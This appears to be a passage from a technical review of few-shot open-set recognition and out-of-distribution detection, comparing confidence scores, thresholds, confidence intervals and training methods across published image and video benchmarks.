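Thresholds can also stop working when the number of known classes changes. *One-Class Meta-Learning* trained a threshold for PEELER in 5-way 1-shot episodes and then tested it with other numbers of classes, and for some of these PEELER rejected every query. The softmax makes this easy to understand. Suppose a query's squared distance to its own prototype is smaller by 2 than its distance to every other prototype. Its top probability is then

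$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-2}},$$

which is 0.88 with two known classes, 0.65 with five and 0.45 with ten. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the query in the first two cases and rejects it in the third, although the query is just as close to its own class each time.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the usual metrics because they take little account of the threshold. It proposes the Area Under the Threshold Curve, which penalises poor separation between the scores of known and unknown inputs. This metric would distinguish a detector with widely spaced scores from one whose scores all lie between 0.96 and 0.99, even if their AUROCs were equal. But it might not reveal the problem with episodes A and B if researchers computed it for each episode and averaged the results, because queries from A would never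 be compared with queries from B.

### The threshold in OOD-MAML

The choice of threshold became a point of dispute over *OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020), an early few-shot detection method. (This is a different Jeong from the first author of *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*.) *OOD-MAML* builds on MAML, which learns initial weights that are easy to adapt. It splits an N-way task into N sub-tasks with one known class each. For a support set of Newfoundlands and pugs, it builds one classifier that separates Newfoundlands from everything else and another that does the same for pugs.

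A classifier trained only on Newfoundlands could simply learn to answer "Newfoundland" every time, so each sub-task also needs examples of what to reject. Jeong and Kim create them in three steps:

1. Start from a few fake images that the method has learned during training, and adapt the classifier to accept the real support images and reject the fakes.
2. Change the fakes in the direction that makes the adapted classifier more likely to get them wrong. They now look more like the known class to the classifier.
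3. Go back to the initial weights and adapt them again, using the real images and both sets of fakes.

At test time, all N classifiers score each query. If every score is below a threshold $\lambda$, the method rejects the query. Otherwise it assigns the query to the highest-scoring class. The number of known classes can change without retraining, and accuracy on miniImageNet fell only gradually, from 63.2% with three classes to 60.4% with five and 58.2% with seven.

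In Jeong and Kim's NeurIPS submission, $\lambda$ was 0.5. They compared the method with two detectors built for plentiful data: ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax probability, and the Mahalanobis distance. Both had thresholds meant to accept 95% of known queries. The main results were the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of unknown queries rejected, and the detection accuracy, which is the share of all queries correctly accepted or rejected.

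In NeurIPS's published reviews of *OOD-MAML* (2020), the first reviewer objected that the comparison might be unfair because the methods' thresholds were set by different rules. The submission had claimed that the new method didn't depend on a threshold, but the reviewer pointed out that 0.5 is a threshold and recommended using 95% for every method. A detector can reach any TNR by rejecting enough queries, so comparing TNRs is fair only if the detectors accept the same share of known queries.

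Jeong and Kim agreed and repeated the experiment. They drew 1,000 one-class tasks from the training classes, scored the known queries, and chose the threshold that accepted 95% of them. The new thresholds were 0.989 for Omniglot, 0.618 for CIFAR-FS and 0.526 for miniImageNet. Since all three were stricter than 0.5, the TNR rose on every dataset, for example from 45.6% to 54.9% on CIFAR-FS. The reviewer was satisfied, and the new results went into the published paper.

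Judging by the published numbers, the problem seems to have remained. Each test episode had 25 known and 25 unknown queries, so the detection accuracy is the average of the TPR and the TNR. The share of known queries accepted (the TPR) is therefore twice the detection accuracy minus the TNR. The last column of this miniImageNet table comes from that calculation.

| Method and target | Unknown queries rejected | Detection accuracy | Implied share of known queries accepted |
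|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-MAML, threshold 0.5 | 63.9% | 62.2% | about 60% |
| OOD-MAML, 95% | 67.7% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| OOD-MAML, 98% | 49.0% | 61.3% | about 74% |
| ODIN with MAML, 95% | 12.1% | 51.2% | about 90% |
| ODIN with prototypical network, 95% | 18.3% | 54.9% | about 92% |
| Mahalanobis with MAML, 95% | 14.3% | 51.1% | about 88% |

On miniImageNet, the OOD-MAML threshold that accepted 95% of known queries from the training classes accepted only about 56% from the test classes. It accepted about 80% on CIFAR-FS and reached the intended 95% only on Omniglot. The paper describes a different rule for the other detectors, based on the support sets of the test tasks, and on miniImageNet they accepted about 90% of known queries. Much of OOD-MAML's lead in TNR, 67.7% against 18.3% for the best of the others, therefore comes from rejecting more queries of both kinds, known and unknown.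 Its lead in detection accuracy is about seven points, and less than five with the 98% target.

Some of the other figures also look wrong. On Omniglot, the same calculation implies that all three older detectors accept more than 100% of known queries at the 95% target. On miniImageNet, their TNRs go up when the target moves from 95% to 98%, although a looser threshold can't reject more unknown queries if nothing else changes. The exact size of OOD-MAML's advantage is therefore uncertain. AUROC would have helped, because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but the paper doesn't report it.

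### Margins of error

The number after a "±" can mean several things. Jeong and Kim report the standard deviation across 1,000 episodes, which was 7.4 points for OOD-MAML's detection accuracy on miniImageNet. Most few-shot papers report a 95% confidence interval for the average instead. If the results of $T$ episodes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the usual interval is the average plus or minus

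$$1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

With a standard deviation of 8 points and 600 episodes, the confidence interval is about 0.6 points either way. Jeong and Kim's 7.4 points would become about 0.5. More episodes narrow the interval, even though they reuse the same photographs.

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, argue that researchers misread these intervals. The intervals cover the results one could expect from drawing new episodes from the same images, but not from new images. To account for new images, Lafargue and colleagues let each image appear in only one episode and stopped when the images ran out. The table shows the accuracy intervals for one of their classifiers, logistic regression on features from the pre-trained encoder CLIP.

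| Dataset | Test images | Usual interval, 600 episodes | Interval with no image reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | ± 0.5 | ± 4.5 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ± 0.9 | ± 5.6 |
| Quickdraw drawings | 7.7 million | ± 0.7 | ± 0.4 |

On the two small datasets, the usual interval was far too narrow to support a claim about new images. On Quickdraw, avoiding repeated images made the interval narrower, because the dataset is large enough for more than 600 episodes without repeats.

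The formula for the confidence interval is the same for AUROC as for classification accuracy. The miniImageNet test set has 12,000 images, and a 5-way 5-shot episode with 75 known and 75 unknown queries uses 175 of them, so at most 68 episodes fit without repeating images. With 68 episodes and a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval would be about ±1.9 points, three times as wide as usual. Even this wider interval wouldn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test classes. Each episode uses ten of the 20 test classes, so at most two episodes can be drawn without sharing classes.

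The usual confidence interval also doesn't measure variation between training runs, because all the episodes test the same trained network. Published results for PEELER with the same kind of encoder differ by two points, which shows that this variation can matter. Researchers would have to train the network several times to measure it.

Sometimes it isn't clear what an interval covers. *One-Class Meta-Learning* reports using 10,000 episodes, yet many of its margins for AUROC on miniImageNet are 0.8 points, and the largest is 2.9. By the usual formula, a margin of 0.8 points would need a standard deviation of about 41 points across episodes. A margin of 2.9 would need about 148, but the largest possible is about 50. At least some of the margins must therefore come from something other than variation across episodes. They may describe differences between runs, since the paper repeated some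 of its experiments five times.

Testing two detectors on the same episodes makes it easier to tell which is better. Some episodes are hard for every method, for instance because the classes are similar, and subtracting one detector's result from the other's removes much of this shared difficulty. If $A$ and $B$ are the two results in an episode,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

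Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on photographs of traffic signs. If both methods had a standard deviation of 8 points, the confidence interval for their difference over 600 episodes would be about ±0.5 points with shared episodes and ±0.9 points with separate ones.

The traffic-sign results also show that the sampling rule can change which method ranks first. With logistic regression and the usual sampling, features from DINO, another pre-trained encoder, scored 83.6% and those from CLIP scored 83.0%. When no image could appear twice, CLIP scored 77.0% and DINO scored 75.6%.

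## Which confidence scores have been compared, and which do best?

Researchers have compared more than a dozen confidence scores in few-shot episodes, and none has performed best in every comparison. Distance to the support examples has been a strong baseline, while results for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) have ranged from competitive to barely better than chance.

### Five formulas

Let $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{x})$ be the embedding of a query $\mathbf{x}$, and let $d_n$ be the distance from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{c}_n$, the prototype of class $n$. Kvinge and colleagues use the unsquared distance here. For every score in this table, a higher value means the query is more likely to belong to a known class.

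| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_n \dfrac{e^{-d_n}}{\sum_m e^{-d_m}}$ |
| Minimum distance | $-\min_n d_n$ |
| Learnable class boundary | $\max_n h(\mathbf{c}_n, \mathbf{z})$ |
| Generic representation (GROOS) | $1 - \dfrac{e^{-d_g}}{e^{-d_g} + \sum_m e^{-d_m}}$ |
| Mahalanobis | $-\min_n (\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_n)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_n)$ |

The learnable class boundary network is Wang, Vicol and colleagues' learned score, and $h$ is the small neural network it uses. In GROOS, $d_g$ is the distance from the query to the generic representation, a fixed point that stands for the data as a whole. Kvinge and colleagues put this point at the origin. Their background detection score uses the GROOS formula with a constant $M$ in place of $d_g$. In the Mahalanobis score, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

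Anyone who implements GROOS from the paper has to choose between two contradictory rules. The score is the fraction in the table, which is the probability of the "unknown" option. When this probability is above the threshold, Kvinge and colleagues accept the query in their main text but reject it in their step-by-step algorithm. The algorithm must be right, because the fraction grows as a query gets closer to the point that represents "unknown". Under the rule in the text, an AUROC of 90.2% would become 9.8%.

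### What the softmax leaves out

Take two known classes and two queries. The near query is at distances 1 and 3 from the prototypes, and the far query is at distances 11 and 13. They have the same MSP:

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-3}} = \frac{e^{-11}}{e^{-11}+e^{-13}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

As with the toy Labrador, MSP depends only on the differences between the distances. Minimum distance easily separates the two queries, with scores of −1 and −11.

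Background detection also separates the two queries, because its constant doesn't grow with the other distances. With $M = 5$, it gives the "unknown" option a probability of 1.6% for the near query and 99.7% for the far one. GROOS may not separate them. If the far query is also at distance 12 from the generic point, GROOS gives it only a 24% probability of being unknown. GROOS therefore needs an encoder that places unknown queries near the generic point as well as far from the prototypes.

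The distance score also discards information, because it ignores every class but the nearest. A dog at distances 5 and 5.1 from "Newfoundland" and "pug" could easily be a third breed with features of both. A dog at distances 5.5 and 12 clearly resembles a Newfoundland more. MSP gives them 0.52 and 0.998, but minimum distance gives the ambiguous dog slightly higher confidence. Only experiments can show which kind of information matters more.

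### GROOS against the simpler scores

GROOS requires a particular arrangement of the embedding space. A photograph of a pug has to be closer to the pug prototype than to anything else when pugs are known. When pugs are unknown, it has to be closer to the generic point than to any of the prototypes that remain. The encoder doesn't know in advance which episode the photograph will appear in, so it has to satisfy both conditions at once:

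$$\text{distance to own prototype} < d_g < \text{distance to every other prototype.}$$

Some arrangements make this impossible. For example, suppose the generic point is at 1 on a number line, the Newfoundland prototype at 0 and the pug prototype at −1. A pug would have to be left of −½ to be closer to its own prototype than to the Newfoundlands', and also right of ½ to be closer to the generic point than to the Newfoundlands', so no position works. Kvinge and colleagues prove that in any arrangement that works, the region for each class borders the region around the generic point. Their plots show the classes spread around this point like the spokes of a wheel.

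They then compared five detectors in 5-way 5-shot episodes, after training on other classes from the same dataset. The table gives AUROCs with a ResNet-18 encoder, plus one column for a four-layer encoder.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | Omniglot | CUB, small encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 88.6% | 89.2% | 99.5% | 66.7% |
| Learnable class boundary | 84.7% | 87.6% | 99.3% | 72.0% |
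| Background | 86.9% | 88.0% | 98.9% | 60.4% |
| GROOS | 90.2% | 90.6% | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| Centered GROOS | 88.4% | 89.5% | 99.5% | 65.4% |

With ResNet-18, GROOS beat minimum distance by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on CUB. The four scores being compared have reported error margins of at most 0.7 points. The Omniglot results are little help in choosing a detector, since all five detectors scored within 0.6 points of each other. Kvinge and colleagues include Omniglot to show that many detectors do well when a strong encoder is used on a simple dataset.

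GROOS's lead is harder to interpret than the margins suggest. Kvinge and colleagues ran the older scores themselves, so every detector had the same encoder and four days of training on the same kind of graphics card. However, Wang, Vicol and colleagues had trained with an extra loss term for unknown queries. Kvinge and colleagues write that their own models did well without such a term, so it is unclear whether the older scores had the benefit of it in this comparison. Training on unknown queries also helps GROOS, because the encoder needs them to learn where the generic point is. Some of the 1.6 points may come from this training and not from the formula.

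With the small encoder, the result on CUB reverses, as it did on CIFAR-100. The learnable class boundary leads by more than five points, and GROOS is no better than minimum distance. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that learning a boundary may work better with fewer dimensions or a less capable encoder. Minimum distance and Centered GROOS transferred best to unfamiliar datasets, so a learned boundary is a risky choice for a user whose images differ from the training data.

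### A comparison that MSP almost won

Mehta and colleagues took detectors designed for plentiful data and tested them in few-shot episodes. Most of their experiments use a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Theirs turns the embedding of each support photograph into weights for a linear classifier, then averages the weights within each class. The table gives 5-way 5-shot AUROCs for scores that need no special training.

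| Score | CIFAR-FS, prototypical network | CIFAR-FS, hypernetwork | miniImageNet, hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| ODIN | 75.3% | 78.7% | 72.9% |
| Entropy | not tested | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.2% | 63.7% | 61.0% |
| pNML | not tested | 60.4% | 56.3% |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the oldest score in the table, beat all the others except ODIN, which performed almost equally well. ODIN divides the class scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and slightly alters the image to raise the model's confidence. In the 5-shot tests, ODIN was almost the same score as MSP because Mehta and colleagues chose a temperature of 1, which has no effect, and the smallest of the three image changes they tried.

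Five photographs per class are too few for a usable covariance matrix, and Mehta and colleagues confirmed this for the Mahalanobis score. pNML has the same weakness because it inverts a matrix built from the support embeddings to estimate how far the prediction for a query could be from the best possible one. On CIFAR-FS with the hypernetwork, going from five to ten examples per class raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis by 3.8 points and that of MSP by 3.0, so the gap barely narrowed.

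Their version of the Mahalanobis score computes a log-density at each of several encoder layers and keeps the highest. This may also be a problem, because the layers have between 64 and 640 features, and log-densities in such different numbers of dimensions are not on a common scale. The maximum could come from the same layer almost every time, even if that layer isn't the most useful.

The gap of nine or ten points between entropy and MSP is surprisingly large. Both scores use the same five class probabilities and give high confidence when one class has nearly all the probability, though they can disagree about less clear cases. In the 10-shot tests, the entropy results for CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet are identical to the last digit, including their margins, so at least one is probably a copying error.

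### MSP against distance on the same embeddings

MSP did well in Mehta and colleagues' comparison, but Wang, Vicol and colleagues found that it did poorly. The results differ partly because Mehta and colleagues left out minimum distance. They showed that MSP beats scores that need a lot of data, but it could still lose to a simple distance.

*Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* (Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues, 2023) made the missing comparison by scoring the embeddings of a trained ResNet-12 encoder in many ways. One of the scores, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), measures how far a query is from the closest support photographs. With one example per class, each support photograph is its class's prototype, so k-NN with a single neighbour is identical to minimum distance. The table gives AUROCs in 5-way episodes.

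| Detector | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP with a nearest-average classifier | 65.0% | 70.6% | 77.4% |
| k-NN | 70.9% | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| Isolation forest | 55.6% | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| OpenMax | 71.3% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Transformation consistency | 70.1% | 76.6% | 81.9% |

On miniImageNet, k-NN beat MSP by almost six points with either one or five examples per class. It also far outperformed the isolation forest, a more elaborate outlier detector. Boudiaf and colleagues note that the more elaborate method usually does better on ordinary high-dimensional benchmarks, and suggest that advanced detectors overfit on so few examples.

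Two methods built for open-set recognition did slightly worse than k-NN on average. OpenMax changes the softmax to include an unknown class. The transformation consistency method of Jeong and colleagues adapts the prototypes with a transformer network and measures how far a query diverges from them. Over five 1-shot tests, three of which used unfamiliar datasets, k-NN beat OpenMax by an average of 1.2 points and transformation consistency by 0.2.

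In the same study, FEAT, which Jeong and colleagues built on, had the worst MSP result among the classifiers that judge each query separately. Its 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 82.0%, but its AUROC with MSP was 53.3%, barely above chance. The transformation consistency method uses the same classifier and so has the same accuracy, but its AUROC was 76.6%. The embeddings therefore clearly contained information about which queries were unknown, but MSP did not capture it.

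Rounding may be the cause. Computers usually store these probabilities with about seven digits. If the top class leads every other class by 20 or more before the softmax, its probability rounds to exactly 1. Squared distances in hundreds of dimensions can easily differ by that much. When most queries have a score of exactly 1, most known-unknown pairs are ties, and the AUROC moves towards 50%. Boudiaf and colleagues also report precision at 90% recall, and FEAT's was exactly 50.00% in all four tests. Ties would produce this number, because the only threshold that reaches 90% recall would put every query on the same side.

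Song, Zhang and Lin (2022), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*, report an AUROC of 63.2% for FEAT, almost ten points higher, with nearly the same accuracy. So naming the score as "MSP" isn't enough to reproduce a result. The result also depends on the scale of the softmax inputs, which changes with the temperature and the way embeddings are normalised. This could explain why MSP did fairly well with the classifiers of Mehta and colleagues but failed in other tests.

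### Training on out-of-episode classes

Changing the score takes the least work of any way to improve detection because the encoder stays the same. *Few-Shot Generalized Category Discovery With Retrieval-Guided Decision Boundary Enhancement* (2025) divides the more ambitious methods into those that change the training loss, those that use transformation consistency, and those that add information about unknown classes.

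PEELER changes the loss by adding the penalty described earlier, which discourages confident predictions on unknown queries. It also replaces the Euclidean distance with a simplified Mahalanobis distance. To avoid estimating the spread of a class from one or five photographs, a second network predicts it from the support images:

$$d(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{c}_n) = \sum_j a_{nj}\,(z_j - c_{nj})^2,$$

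where $a_{nj}$ is the weight of coordinate $j$ for class $n$. The network learns over thousands of episodes which coordinates should count for a given kind of class, so it doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix.

*Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* tests the two ideas separately. In 5-shot episodes on miniImageNet, a prototypical network had an AUROC of 66.0%. The penalty on unknown queries raised it to 67.9%, the learned distance alone to 66.5%, and both together to 69.9%. In 1-shot episodes, the learned distance alone made little difference (58.7% against 58.9%), while the full method reached 61.7%. The learned distance seems to need unknown queries in training, probably because training on known queries alone does little to tighten the boundaries.

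The out-of-episode classifier of Wang, Vicol and colleagues trains on the same kind of data with a yes-or-no objective. Mehta and colleagues describe their implementation as follows. If $s(\mathbf{x})$ is the confidence score and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns it into a probability, training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{known}} \log \sigma(s(\mathbf{x})) \;-\; \sum_{\text{unknown}} \log\bigl(1-\sigma(s(\mathbf{x}))\bigr).$$

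The paper defines $s$ as the logarithm of the top class probability. A log-probability is never above zero, so $\sigma(s)$ is never above one half, and the model could not become confident that any query is known. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the paper's results may understate the method's performance.

They compare it with outlier exposure, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when a query belongs to none of them, and with their own method, HyperMix. HyperMix has two parts. OOE-Mix trains on blends of known and out-of-episode images. ParamMix blends pairs of support images from the known classes and uses the blends alongside the originals to produce the classifier's weights. All AUROCs below are for 5-shot episodes.

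| Training | CIFAR-FS, prototypical network | CIFAR-FS, hypernetwork | miniImageNet, hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known queries only, scored by MSP | 75.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| Out-of-episode classifier | 74.3% | 79.1% | 72.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 73.1% | 81.7% | 73.8% |
| ParamMix only | not tested | 79.2% | 73.9% |
| OOE-Mix only | not tested | 81.1% | 74.8% |
| HyperMix | not tested | 82.4% | 75.0% |

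HyperMix did best in both hypernetwork tests. On CIFAR-FS, it improved on MSP by 4.0 points, but plain outlier exposure accounts for 3.3 of those, so most of the gain comes simply from including unknown queries in training. With ten examples per class, OOE-Mix alone did better on CIFAR-FS than the full HyperMix method (84.1% against 83.2%).

The HyperMix paper also doesn't compare its method with distance-based scores. HyperMix reached 75.0% on miniImageNet. With the same number of ways and shots and no special training, k-NN did slightly better in the study by Boudiaf and colleagues, at 76.2%. The encoders were trained differently, so this doesn't show that k-NN is better, but a large improvement over MSP isn't necessarily an improvement over the best simple score.

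### Does this training make the test easier?

The unknown classes in training never appear in the test, so a model can't rely on memorising them, but it can still learn how unknown queries from this dataset tend to differ from known ones. This training doesn't always help. Training the prototypical network on out-of-episode queries lowered its AUROC by one to two points and its accuracy on known queries from 80.1% to 76.5% with the out-of-episode classifier and to 78.3% with outlier exposure.

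Mehta and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing the unknown queries. OOE-Mix had an AUROC of 83.5% and ParamMix 80.6% when the queries blended a known image with an out-of-episode image. When the queries blended two known classes, such as a Newfoundland and a pug, OOE-Mix fell to 61.0% and ParamMix to 65.9%. Each method beat the other on the unknown inputs that resembled its own training images. HyperMix, which trains on both kinds, scored only 62.0% on blends of two known classes.

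Blended dog images are artificial, but the result supports Jeong and colleagues' objection that detection depends on which unknown inputs a model is trained on. A fairer comparison would give every method the same training queries, then test them all on at least one other kind of unknown input.

Song and colleagues take unknown examples from the backgrounds of the support photographs. They repeatedly suppress the regions that the classifier relies on most until mostly background remains. They then label the background features "unknown" and use them to fit one or more extra classes for each episode. Unlike out-of-episode images, these examples come from the user's own data. The method still trains its encoder on episodes with unknown queries.

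The method had its largest gains on birds, where the known and unknown classes are especially similar, even though a photograph's background may do little to separate similar classes. A lawn behind a Newfoundland, for example, doesn't help distinguish it from a Labrador. On CUB, the bird dataset, 5-shot AUROC rose from 75.1% for the baseline, which compares embeddings by cosine similarity, to 83.7%. On miniImageNet it rose only from 76.0% to 78.2%. Accuracy on the known birds also improved, from 76.2% to 81.1%, so the gains may have come from the network learning to ignore the background and use features of the bird.

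Mislabelled support images can affect out-of-distribution detection more than the choice of method does. Mehta and colleagues replaced some support images with images from other classes but kept the original labels. On CIFAR-FS, raising the share of wrong images from 10% to 40% lowered the AUROC of HyperMix from 81.9% to 66.4% and that of MSP from 79.9% to 63.9%. HyperMix stayed ahead throughout, but only by two or three points, while both methods lost about 16. A user with limited time may gain more from checking the labels than from changing the detector.

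### Video episodes in 2026

The basic test has changed little. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) still used N-way K-shot episodes with separate sets of known and unknown queries. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) extended the test to video. For example, a support set might contain a few clips of each of five actions, and the model has to reject clips of any other action.

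They compared four approaches on five datasets. The baseline is trained only on known queries, while the other three are also trained on unknown ones. The second model adds an entropy penalty much like PEELER's, and the third adds a "garbage" class with its own learned prototype. Their own method, the feature-residual discriminator, subtracts the features of the closest support class from those of the query, and a small network uses the difference to predict whether the query is known. The table gives 5-way 5-shot AUROCs for SAFSAR, the stronger of their two video models.

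| Dataset | Baseline | Entropy penalty | Garbage class | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 71.5% | 74.6% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| SSv2 | 77.1% | 79.6% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| NTURGBD | 91.4% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| HMDB51 | 81.8% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 87.9% |
| UCF101 | 98.0% | 98.3% | 81.9% | 98.9% |

The discriminator did best on every dataset and had the highest accuracy on known actions. Like the learnable class boundary, it is a small network that compares a query with a class, so learned scores can work well with a strong encoder after all. The garbage class was unreliable. Its single prototype has to represent every other action, a difficulty Gao and colleagues also had with their "none of the above" class for text.

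The comparison was not completely even. On HMDB51 and UCF101, Berti and colleagues stopped training the other three models after 1,000 steps because those models had begun to overfit, but they trained the discriminator for longer. The HMDB51 result also depends on very few actions. The dataset has only ten test classes, so whichever five are known, the other five must be the unknown ones.

For the SAFSAR baseline, Berti and colleagues used the maximum logit, the largest class score before the softmax. It consistently beat MSP on SSv2 with one example per class, which they attribute to the softmax hiding the size of the scores. Their other video model, STRM, produces class scores without fixed bounds, so they used MSP for its baseline. The discriminator beat the baseline by 7 to 18 points with STRM, but by 1 to 6 with SAFSAR. Part of the larger lead may therefore reflect a weaker baseline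 score.

The STRM baseline also has a numerical inconsistency. Besides AUROC, Berti and colleagues report the open-set classification rate (OSCR), the area under a similar curve in which a known query counts only if the model both accepts it and labels it correctly. With the same scores and the same way of combining episodes, OSCR can't be higher than AUROC, because every known query that counts toward OSCR also counts toward AUROC. Yet on NTURGBD the STRM baseline has an OSCR of 80.3% and an AUROC of 74.7%, and OSCR is also higher on Diving48 and UCF101. The two metrics must differ in some other way, and until someone explains the difference, the SAFSAR results are the safer evidence.

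### Scores that use the other queries

Every score above except Centered GROOS is computed separately for each query. If the whole collection of photographs is available at the start, transductive methods can also use the unlabelled ones, for example to detect that many of them form a cluster close to the "pug" prototype.

Transductive methods designed for ordinary few-shot classification can badly harm detection. Boudiaf and colleagues tested five of these methods with unknown queries included. The table compares two of the five with their own method, OSLO, on miniImageNet.

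| Method | 1-shot accuracy | 1-shot AUROC | 5-shot accuracy | 5-shot AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average with MSP, each query separately | 65.9% | 65.0% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| LaplacianShot | 70.6% | 53.1% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| TIM | 67.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 67.2% |
| OSLO | 71.7% | 74.9% | 83.4% | 82.6% |

LaplacianShot and TIM improved accuracy but lowered AUROC. Both methods treat every query as belonging to a known class, so they adjust the classifier to fit queries from unknown classes too. Afterwards, the classifier is about as confident on those queries as on queries from known classes.

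OSLO gives each query a weight between 0 and 1, called its inlierness, which also serves as its confidence score. It works in a loop:

1. Start with the usual prototypes, and give every support photograph an inlierness of 1.
2. Give each query a higher inlierness the closer it is to the prototypes of its likely classes.
3. Update each query's class probabilities, and spread them more evenly if its inlierness is low.
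4. Recompute the prototypes from the support photographs and the queries together, then return to step 2.

If $\xi_i$ is the inlierness of photograph $i$, $q_{in}$ its probability of belonging to class $n$ and $\mathbf{z}_i$ its embedding, the new prototype is

$$\mathbf{c}_n = \frac{\sum_i \xi_i\, q_{in}\, \mathbf{z}_i}{\sum_i \xi_i\, q_{in}}.$$

A query that looks unknown therefore has little influence on the prototypes. In the 1-shot test on miniImageNet, AUROC rose from 71.8% after the first update, about the same as k-NN, to 74.9% at the end. When Boudiaf and colleagues left inlierness out of the updates, AUROC fell to 65.0%.

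The share of unknown queries can affect such a method, because low weights add up. For example, a "Newfoundland" class might have one support photograph and be assigned 15 Newfoundland queries with an inlierness of 0.6 and 15 Labrador queries with an inlierness of 0.2. The total weight is 1 + 9 + 3 = 13, and the Labradors supply 23% of the new prototype. With 150 Labradors at the same inlierness, the total is 40 and the Labradors supply 75%. This moves the prototype most of the way to the wrong breed, which would raise the Labradors' inlierness in the next round.

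Centered GROOS depends more directly on the share of unknown queries, because its reference point is the average of all the embeddings in the episode. In the tests by Kvinge and colleagues, an episode had 25 support photographs, 40 known queries and 40 unknown ones, so unknown photographs made up 38% of the average. With only two unknown queries, they would make up 3%. If the known photographs averaged 0 on some coordinate and the unknown ones averaged 10, the reference point would move from 3.8 to 0.3, much closer to the known classes it is meant to contrast with.

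Boudiaf and colleagues varied the number of queries from 10 to 300, but always kept half of them unknown. More queries helped OSLO, and with only one query per known class it was close to k-NN. The experiment doesn't show what happens when unknown photographs are rare or very common. *EOL* (2024) uses episodes with unequal numbers of known and unknown queries. Its method builds on OSTIM, an earlier transductive method, and balances the influence of the two groups on the result. It reports average gains of 1.3 to 6.1 points over earlier methods of the same type. These methods don't help a system that has to answer for each photograph before the next arrives, so k-NN or minimum distance remains the natural baseline there.

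## Does detecting unknown inputs show that a model's uncertainty is sound?

Researchers often use OOD detection to judge the quality of a model's uncertainty estimates. A high AUROC is some evidence that the estimates are good, but a score can separate known from unknown queries without measuring uncertainty well. A model with accurate probabilities can also fail to detect unknown classes.

### Lack of knowledge and noise in the data

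Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited, biased or incomplete training data and describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness. The uncertainty is aleatoric when a photograph is so dark that even a breeder couldn't name the breed, and more training photographs won't help. If a clear photograph shows a brown Newfoundland but every Newfoundland in the support set is black, the uncertainty is epistemic, and one brown example might remove it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering.

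A single set of class probabilities can't separate the two. A common solution is to train several classifiers and measure how much they disagree. If $H$ is the entropy, $p_m$ the probabilities from classifier $m$ and $\bar{p}$ their average over $M$ classifiers, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic},$$

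where the epistemic part is whatever remains. Suppose there are two classifiers, and both give the dark photograph a 50% chance of showing a Newfoundland and a 50% chance of showing a pug. The total is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. For the brown dog, one classifier is 99% sure of "Newfoundland" and the other is 99% sure of "pug". The averaged probabilities are again 50% each, so the total is still 0.693, but the aleatoric part is only 0.056 and the epistemic part is 0.637. The MSP of the average is 0.5 for both photographs.

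### The inference, premise by premise

The case for treating OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty runs like this:

1. Epistemic uncertainty about an input falls as the training data includes more inputs like it.
2. OOD inputs are unlike the training data, so epistemic uncertainty should be higher for them than for known inputs.
3. A model that estimates this uncertainty well will therefore give OOD inputs higher estimates, and its AUROC will be high.
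4. So a high AUROC is a sign of good estimates.

*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) relies on a link between uncertainty and the presence of similar images in the training data. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) says the test assumes that uncertainty is higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) calls strong OOD detection "an indication of a good epistemic uncertainty representation".

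Detecting unknown inputs well doesn't strictly show that a model's uncertainty is sound, because bad uncertainty estimates can also give a high AUROC. The out-of-episode test rules out scores that ignore the support set, but distance to the nearest prototype can do well on it, and a distance of 4 can't be read as a probability that the label is wrong.

Few-shot learning also weakens the claim that uncertainty should be higher for unknown inputs. Snell and Zemel point out that a shortage of labels is a source of epistemic uncertainty. If the support set contains five black Newfoundlands, a good model should be unsure about a brown one, perhaps as unsure as it is about a Labrador.

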